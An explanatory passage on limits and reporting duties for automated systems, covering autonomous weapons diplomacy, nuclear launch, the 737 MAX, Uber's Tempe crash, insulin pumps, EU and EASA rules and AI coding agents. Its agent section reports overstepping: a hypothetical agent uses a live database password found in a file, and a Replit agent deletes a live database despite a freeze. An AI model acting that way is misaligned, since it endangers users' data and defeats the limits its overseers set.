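| Japan (2024–2025) | "human involvement" | The government will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that lack it |

Britain is unusually open about allowing a person to make all their decisions in advance. Its policy would accept a drone that hunts radars within a ten-kilometre square, provided the area, time and type of target were limited tightly enough for the situation. NATO's principles come closer to a right to intervene. They also call for AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", so they contain both a limit and a reporting duty, though in very general terms.

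Japan's wording sounds the strictest because it rules out a class of weapon. Under guidelines from June 2025, its defence ministry also sorts AI projects by risk and, before development, reviews the riskier ones for legal compliance and human involvement. How strict the policy is in practice depends largely on what counts as involvement. If setting the area on the map is enough, Japan and Britain would allow much the same weapons.

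Campaigners wanted a phrase that would exclude nominal control, and in 2013 Article 36, a British group, proposed *meaningful human control*. In a 2016 paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed its requirements: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, a person who can act in time, and someone accountable for the result. By this standard, a soldier who clicks "accept" without any information has no meaningful control, even though the directive would class the weapon as semi-autonomous.

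The United States has resisted the word "control". American officials argue that a soldier who fires a guided missile stops controlling it at launch but has still exercised judgment about where it goes. This objection is reasonable if "control" means only steering, but it is weaker against Roff and Moyes, who also include the choice of target and the information behind it. "Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", but it does set a minimum, because a person who has no information or no time cannot meet it.

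### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons and in 1995 banned lasers designed to blind people. A group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. Its 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines American, British and campaigners' terms without giving any of them priority.

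The treaty's review conference in November 2026 had to decide whether to turn this work into negotiations on binding rules. All 128 parties have to agree to any decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The talks ran through the last night and broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

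The conference instead asked states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), reports that the experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding.

The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both Russia and the United States. Both countries have long argued that the existing law of war is enough. Russia has also insisted that each state decide for itself what form human control takes. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 political declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by late 2024.

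European states agreed that rules were needed but not on how fast to write them. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a binding treaty within a year. In 2022, France, Germany and several others had proposed a two-part approach in which states would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. Hardly any army wants a weapon its commanders can't control, so the approach is valuable mostly for its regulations.

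Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those designed to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also wants these weapons kept away from civilians, and wants people to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

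The limits on area and surroundings matter because the same software can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Suppose a drone searching for missile launchers recognises 95% of them and mistakes 2% of ordinary trucks for launchers. The table shows the average result if it attacks everything it identifies as a launcher.

| Area | Launchers | Trucks | Launchers attacked | Trucks attacked | Share of attacks that hit trucks |
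|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with main roads | 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |
| Small, with one minor road | 5 | 50 | 4.75 | 1 | 17% |
| Empty desert | 5 | 0 | 4.75 | 0 | 0% |

A commander who knew only that the drone was "95% accurate" could not tell these cases apart. Limiting the drone's area would protect more people here than modestly improving its software, since even with half the error rate it would still hit five trucks by mistake on the main roads. The limit works only if the commander has good information about the traffic, and traffic can change after launch.

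The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so any state can block a binding text again. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind the countries best able to build such weapons.

### Speed, jamming and rivals

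One practical reason militaries want weapons that can fire without human approval is speed. A missile flying just above the sea at 700 metres a second might appear over a ship's horizon 28 kilometres away and hit the ship 40 seconds later. If ten came at once, a crew that approved each shot would have four seconds per missile.

Most attacks leave much more time. A drone looking for parked vehicles may circle for an hour, and a planned strike on a building may take days to prepare. Armies create some of the time pressure themselves by using software that proposes targets faster than their staff can check them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that people may be unable to keep up. An army with this problem could hire more analysts or attack fewer targets.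 The speed argument therefore justifies automatic defence against incoming missiles, since such defence can be kept within narrow limits, but it gives little support for automatic attacks on stationary targets.

Jamming makes human control harder to maintain, because an operator can't approve a strike by a drone whose radio link has failed. The Congressional Research Service says fully autonomous weapons are expected to be used in operations without reliable communications. One partial solution is for a person to choose the target before the link fails. In Ukraine, some drones keep following a target that the pilot has already picked, so they are only semi-autonomous. Others trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect but which limits their range.

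Neither method helps with a weapon that has to find moving targets far behind the front. If a commander wants to use one there, the best available limit is to restrict it to a narrow class of targets in a small area, such as warships in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have left. An army that refuses to use the weapon even within those limits will sometimes have to let a real target escape, and supporters of a ban have to accept that military disadvantage.

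One argument against requiring human approval is that a country that requires it will lose to one that doesn't. American officials have said they may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do. Armies can face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies. A treaty is the usual remedy, but a treaty requiring human approval would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for approval, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

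A country that distrusts a rival's promises has good reason to prepare defences against the rival's autonomous weapons, but little reason to abandon limits that protect its own side from accidents like those in 2003, when Patriot batteries killed three coalition airmen. An army can gain a great deal from automating navigation, search and defence while people still decide which targets to attack.

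### Law, responsibility and error

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions. They must also not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This last rule is the hardest for a machine to apply. Whether a bridge is worth the likely deaths of three civilians depends on what else is happening in the war, and the answer can change in an hour. The Red Cross argues that these duties fall on people, who can't hand them to a weapon.

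The United States replies that people can carry out these duties in advance. A commander who sends a weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea has already considered the risk to civilians and doesn't need to make a new judgment for each ship. This seems right for narrow missions, but it becomes less convincing as missions grow longer and cover larger areas, because the commander's knowledge goes out of date while the weapon is still acting on it.

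Others worry that nobody would be responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it could be unfair to blame a programmer who had warned that the machine might err, or a commander who could not predict what it would do, and that blaming the machine makes no sense. Defenders of these weapons answer that the commander who launches one is responsible, as with any other weapon. The directive does require people to use them carefully and lawfully.

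That reply works when the commander knew the risks. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent or at least recklessness, which is difficult if the weapon failed in a way that no test had revealed. The state would still owe compensation for a violation of the law, but a prosecutor might have no individual to charge. Records of the target data and of what the operator saw would help investigators tell a reckless launch from a hidden fault. Without those records, the blame could easily fall on whoever was closest to the controls.

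A strong reply to the argument from error is that people also make terrible mistakes. The crew that shot down Iran Air 655 acted contrary to largely correct data from its own combat system. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automatic identification and tracking could help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If tests showed this for a particular weapon and setting, requiring human approval there could lead to more civilian deaths.

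Average accuracy does not show whether many weapons will make the same mistake. If a tired gunner misreads a screen, the next gunner may read it correctly. But if 1,000 drones run the same software and it mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, all of them will make that mistake until someone corrects it. An enemy who discovers the fault can also trigger it, for instance by parking such vehicles beside a hospital. A fair comparison with human crews would therefore need to include opponents trying to fool the software. Kelly's bill would require independent testers to attempt this before the military fields any weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision.

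### Nuclear launch

The decision to launch a nuclear weapon is the clearest case for an absolute limit, with no exception for urgency or a sufficiently reliable machine. A mistake could kill millions of people and start a war that nobody can stop. Speed is also a weaker argument for letting a machine decide than it seems. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a country with nuclear submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to launch on the first warning.

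Britain, France and the United States declared in 2022 that they would keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. American law does not go as far. In the defence act for 2025, Congress adopted a statement of policy, rather than a prohibition, that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

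According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would add a categorical ban on using autonomy or AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. Unlike the nuclear rule, the committee's rule for other weapons leaves room to argue about how much human judgment is appropriate. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes it as forbidding lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

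China and the United States have agreed on the principle, though only in statements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed more broadly that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The 2024 statement is more useful because it specifies the decision humans should control, whereas "involved" could describe someone who only starts the system as well as the officer who approves a strike.

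Neither statement provides for inspection. The best argument for an automatic launch system is that it would deter an enemy who hopes to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, but as far as outsiders know, it still relied on a small crew in a bunker to make the launch. A government can reduce the danger without an automatic system by naming successors and giving officers instructions in advance.

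The Senate committee's ban on machine launch decisions would not prevent software from detecting an attack or recommending a response, and the committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov could doubt the warning because he could see how many missiles it reported and compare it with a separate source. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single message that an attack was under way, he would still have had the authority to judge it a false alarm, but much less reason to do so.

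## Limits and reports in aircraft, cars and medical devices

Makers of airliners, cars and medical devices answer to civilian regulators, whereas armed forces write most of their own rules for weapons and keep many test results secret. After a serious civilian accident, investigators often publish what the machine did, sometimes to a tenth of a second. The investigators' records show how a limit or a report failed and what regulators changed afterwards.

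### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In tight turns and near a stall, the engines' size and position make the control column lighter to pull than American rules allow. To remedy this, Boeing added MCAS, the flight-control software it left out of the pilots' manual. When the *angle of attack* (the angle at which the air meets the wing) became too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It acted without the pilots' approval and without alerting them, though they could counter it with switches.

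On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA (2020) traced both crashes to the same weakness, which let false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, describes how Boeing expanded the authority of its MCAS software. The original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 of the 4.2 degrees available in the nose-down direction. After flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016. The JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign system" to a "much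 more aggressive" one.

Boeing limited each MCAS activation to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement but did not limit the total across activations. If a pilot used the trim switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Two activations without correction were enough to move the stabiliser to the end of its range.

Boeing rated a mistaken activation as "major", a category that allows a failure probability of up to one in 100,000. The next category, "hazardous", allows one in ten million and generally requires two sensors. KNKT estimated that the fleet had suffered one sensor failure per million flight hours, which was within the limit for "major" but ten times the limit for "hazardous". The estimate is rough because it rests on a single failure.

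The rating in turn depended on how well pilots would cope. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a failed sensor. The test pilots therefore faced the nose-down push without the alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read 21 degrees higher than the right one. The column shook continuously to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the captain's and first officer's displays disagreed about speed and altitude. No message mentioned MCAS. The stabiliser's trim wheel turned beside the pilots, but the shaking column may have drowned out the sound. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled this most natural override while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back.

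The captain kept the aircraft under control with the trim switch. He then handed over to the first officer, who used the switch too briefly, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the 75 pounds that the regulations allow.

The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. That crew went through 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they switched off the stabiliser's motor and flew on by hand. The FAA concluded from their success that an average crew could handle the problem, and issued a revised procedure as an interim measure. But one crew's recovery was very weak evidence of how often other crews would recover. The Ethiopian crash came four months later.

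Boeing had also reduced what pilots could learn about MCAS. Starting in March 2016, the month it raised the limit, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the manual, arguing that the software worked in the background and existing procedures would cover a failure. The FAA agreed. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to be standard and tell pilots when the two sensors gave different readings, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

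The repair changed both the limit and the report.

| | Original MCAS | Repaired MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit: sensors** | Used one | Compares two, and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| **Limit: repetition** | Could act again after each use of the trim switch | Acts once each time the angle becomes too high |
| **Limit: total movement** | None | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |
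| **Report: sensors disagree** | Only with the optional gauge | Always |
| **Report: MCAS has shut down because the sensors differ** | None, since it did not compare them | A caution and a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light |
| **Report: existence of MCAS** | Left out of the manual | Part of pilots' training |

The FAA relied mainly on the new limits. It required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, so the pilots have nothing urgent to do when the "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light comes on. Boeing kept the 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement for a single activation, because the aircraft still needs that much near a stall.

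The repaired MCAS can still run on one sensor. If the electronics detect that a sensor has failed, for instance because of a broken wire, MCAS continues with the other one. The FAA considered a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and a false reading could then cause only one activation. The two warnings have different thresholds. "AOA DISAGREE" appears only when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, so at a difference of 7 degrees, pilots would learn that the trim system had failed but not that the sensors disagreed.

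In November 2020, an FAA directive made the repair compulsory. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the new flight-control software and the disagreement alert among the four design changes. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. This duty begins long before the aircraft's first flight.

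### Uber's test car in Tempe

Unlike MCAS, which had too much authority, the software in a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, had too little authority to act in an emergency, and it did not alert the person who was supposed to intervene.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crossing. A test operator was in the driver's seat. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents.

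| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then moving along the next lane |
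| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and the software holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software discarded its record of her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

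The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If avoiding a crash required more, the software waited one second, without sounding an alert, while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It then braked at its limit only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gently, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

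Uber had in effect left the operator to handle the emergency without alerting her to it. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had signalled that it was handing back control, and the operator took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster to an urgent alarm. But to give her three seconds, the software would have had to report its uncertainty while it was still switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object". Reporting uncertainty that early would also cause false alarms on ordinary streets.

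Giving the software more authority would have helped much only if Uber had also relaxed its limit on how quickly braking could build up. The speeds in the table imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. With Uber's limit on the build-up still in place, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

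The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 cases and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

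The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. People are known to pay less attention when they watch a reliable machine, and she had driven the route in automated mode 73 times before. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to supervise operators as contributing causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Although she was looking away, her case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better than most.

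Uber then let its software brake up to its limit to soften a crash, made it keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and left Volvo's systems switched on. These changes gave the machine more authority and restored a warning. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The car would then have been about 80 metres away, far enough for a gentle stop.

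The federal response was mostly about reporting. The NTSB asked the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA answered this and other recommendations in a letter (NHTSA, 2020). In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The reports help the regulator spot patterns, but the order doesn't limit what a test car may do.

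### UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an international rule for cars, deals with the handover much more precisely. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver does something else. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, not including the United States, which doesn't approve cars under the UN system.

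The regulation allows a car to drive itself only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment of June 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. It took effect in January 2023.

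Within those limits, the driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must keep checking that the driver is available, for example from eye or head movements. A display shows whether the system is active or has failed. When the car approaches its limit, it issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over that escalates within four seconds. The UNECE explains in an earlier version of the text that screens the driver was using for other activities must switch off when the demand is issued. The rule doesn't cover phones, so a driver looking at one can overlook the request more easily than a driver watching a film on one of these screens.

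If the driver does not respond, the car starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre* and stops with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once after a severe fault. It should normally brake at less than 4 metres per second squared so that cars behind can react.

These times show why a higher limit needs an earlier report. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must signal the driver to take over early enough to wait ten seconds and still stop in time. At 60 km/h, it travels 167 metres while waiting and 35 metres while stopping, so it must signal about 200 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while stopping, so it must signal more than half a kilometre ahead.

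The ten seconds do not apply to a sudden obstacle. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake at once, with full force if necessary, without waiting for the driver. Uber had not given its car the authority to do this.

A recorder stores the time at which the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre. Its main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. Investigators of a crash like the one in Tempe would also need to know how the software had classified the pedestrian, which a list of handovers would not show.

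The limits also make the feature less valuable to buyers. Mercedes-Benz received the first German approval in December 2021, for speeds up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. In early 2026 it left the feature out of its revised S-Class after weak demand.

Fully driverless cars need a different rule, since nobody is there to answer a transition demand. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the same UN forum adopted one on 24 June 2026. It consists of a new UN regulation, number 185, and a parallel technical regulation for countries that use a different approval system. Neither relies on a single speed limit for every car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel text requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulations, on tracks and on roads, and to write a safety case arguing that the car can handle the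 whole driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the UN regulation in similar terms.

The manufacturer therefore proposes much of the limit and has to defend it with evidence. Because there is no driver to inform, the rules call for manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and report to the authorities instead. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* also mentions onboard data storage. Reports to the authorities can lead to tighter limits later but can't stop a mistake as it happens, so the car needs its own fallback. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation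 of this technology".

### Automated insulin pumps

If a driver ignores a request, the car can still stop. A machine that controls a drug may not have such a simple fallback. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time to keep their blood sugar down. Too little makes them ill over hours or days, but too much can make them unconscious much sooner and can kill them. Stopping the pump doesn't remove the insulin it has already delivered.

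In a *closed-loop* system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it without the user's approval. Requiring approval every five minutes, day and night, would defeat the purpose of automating the doses. Most systems on sale are hybrids, because the user still has to tell the system about meals. In a six-month trial of 168 people published in 2019, the share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% among users of one such system, Tandem's Control-IQ. It stayed at 59% in a group with a sensor and pump but no automatic control.

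When glucose is heading too high, Control-IQ may give an extra dose of insulin at most once an hour, and only 60% of the dose it calculates. Suppose a faulty sensor shows a steady 210 milligrams per decilitre when the true value is 130, and one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose by 50. The software calculates a dose of two units to reach its target of 110. That dose would lower the true value to 30, which can cause a seizure. The permitted 1.2 units would lower it to 70, the bottom of the normal range.

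The limit gives the user time to notice symptoms and test a drop of blood, though it doesn't detect the bad reading. If the reading stays wrong, later doses could still add up, as the repeated commands of MCAS did. To guard against this, the software reduces each new dose by the amount of insulin still working from earlier ones.

Like the original MCAS, these systems usually depend on a single sensor. In November 2025, Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors might read too low, and reported seven deaths and more than 700 serious injuries possibly linked to them. These figures cover all users of the sensors, many of whom dose by hand. A pump relying on a sensor that read too low would have withheld insulin the user needed. A second sensor would allow a comparison, but would put another device on the skin and roughly double the cost.

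An earlier system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, left automatic mode if it had delivered insulin at its maximum rate for four hours or its minimum rate for two and a half, since either could mean that the sensor was wrong or the tube was leaking. It then gave a fixed low dose for up to 90 minutes while it waited for the user to respond. The frequent requests put some users off. In a group that Stanford researchers followed, about a third stopped using automatic mode within a year, most often because of trouble with the sensor.

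If Control-IQ loses the sensor's signal for 20 minutes, the pump returns to a steady rate that the user and doctor have programmed. This is sensible because stopping the insulin would eventually be dangerous, and continuing to adjust the dose would mean guessing. The international standard for medical devices of this type, IEC 60601-1-10, also covers fallback modes. A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. An alarm for low glucose predicted within minutes therefore needs a more urgent sound than one for an insulin cartridge that will run out tonight.

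The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a specific rule for insulin-dosing software since it authorised Control-IQ in 2019. Manufacturers must show that treatment stays safe when the system's parts lose contact with each other, and the software must store its commands, alarms and faults. They must also control the risks of a wrong dose, but the rule sets no maximum dose, which would make little sense when one person needs several times as much insulin as another. Manufacturers, doctors and users set the limits instead.

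The part of a device that reports to the user can itself cause harm. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of the phone app that displays data from its insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra radio traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump could shut down. The FDA had counted 224 injuries by mid-April, although the dosing software had stayed within its limits.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

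Each of these rules covers one kind of machine, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act applies the same requirements to "high-risk" AI in many fields, including recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with oversight measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and setting.

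The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 does not generally limit what an AI may decide. A system can act without prior approval, provided that a person can step in and that this oversight is adequate for the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

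The reporting duty is similarly indirect. People can't interpret an output without information about it, and other articles require instructions for users and automatic logs. But Article 14 does not require a system to report each decision or give its reasons before acting. A company could satisfy much of the article with a good manual, a clear screen and a stop button. Whether these make oversight effective depends on the staff and how much time they have, and the law largely leaves both to the organisation that uses the system.

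The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Amendments known as the digital omnibus postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The requirements cover an insulin pump only if its software meets the Act's definition of AI, and software that follows a simple set of fixed rules may not.

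Aircraft and cars are largely outside Article 14. The Act leaves them to their own regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules.

### Levels for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already begun to write such rules. Its 2024 guidance sorts AI by how much authority remains with the pilot or controller.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
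|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Limited, and only when the AI raises an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A level describes a limit without establishing that it is the right one. The applicant chooses a level for each function and must meet its objectives, which become more demanding as the AI gains authority. These include explanations that suit the user's needs and the time available, since a pilot on final approach needs a much shorter explanation than one planning a route. The guidance therefore calls for both a limit and a report, and it is more specific than Article 14 about the report.

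At level 3A, the person's authority depends completely on the report. Someone who can intervene only after an alert cannot correct a mistake that the AI fails to detect, and Uber's software detected its mistake 1.2 seconds before the impact. EASA has moved cautiously, and the detailed specifications it proposed in November 2025 cover only levels 1 and 2.

The proposal also covers only software that learns from data. MCAS followed fixed formulas, so a similar system today would not need an AI level. Its makers would instead have to meet the ordinary rules for flight controls, which already applied when the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017.

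## Limits and reports for AI agents

Airliners, cars and insulin pumps each do one job, so regulators can write rules for that job. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions through software tools. It can do many of the things people do on a computer, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. Developers therefore limit which tools it can use and choose which actions need a person's approval.

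### One coding task

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why the checkout page charges some customers tax twice, and to fix it. She sets these limits first:

| Kind of limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read and search files, edit files in the project folder, run tests |
| Approval gate | Installing new software, adding the fix to the live shop |
| Spending | $20 of computing |
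| Time | One hour |
| Stop command | One key halts the agent and every program it has started |

The agent finds two functions that both add tax and removes one. It needs no approval because the project keeps every earlier version of a file, so the developer can undo the edit. One test then fails because it needs a database. The agent finds a password for the live customer database in a settings file and tries to connect. The attempt fails because the agent runs in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no connection to the live shop. The agent reports the problem, and the developer gives it a test database of invented customers.

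The tests now pass, and the agent asks to add the fix to the live shop. If the developer is at lunch, the request waits. When the hour is up, the agent stops and leaves its work in a separate copy of the code, where it affects no customers.

The stop command prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If the developer pressed the key while the agent was converting a database, half the records might be in the new format and half in the old, and she would need a backup to restore the original database.

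The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a model can disregard an instruction. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the company responded by changing the system's structure. It separated development data from live data, made lost data easier to restore and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes sandboxing as a way to make agents much easier to oversee.

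### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to the tax error.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer plans and writes the fix, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
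| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the fix, and asks her how the tax should work |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs her consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

An agent could work at any of these levels with the same model and tools. The essay therefore treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision.

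Usage data give this claim some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped or its user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so more capable models were probably not the only cause.

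The essay proposes *autonomy certificates*, in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work with particular tools in a particular setting. To find an agent's level, testers would let it attempt tasks alone and then add human help until it succeeded. This test measures how much help the agent needs, not how much it is free to do, so an incompetent agent could get a low rating even if it had no limits on its actions. A useful certificate would also have to show that the agent stops where it should.

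### A maximum level for each security action

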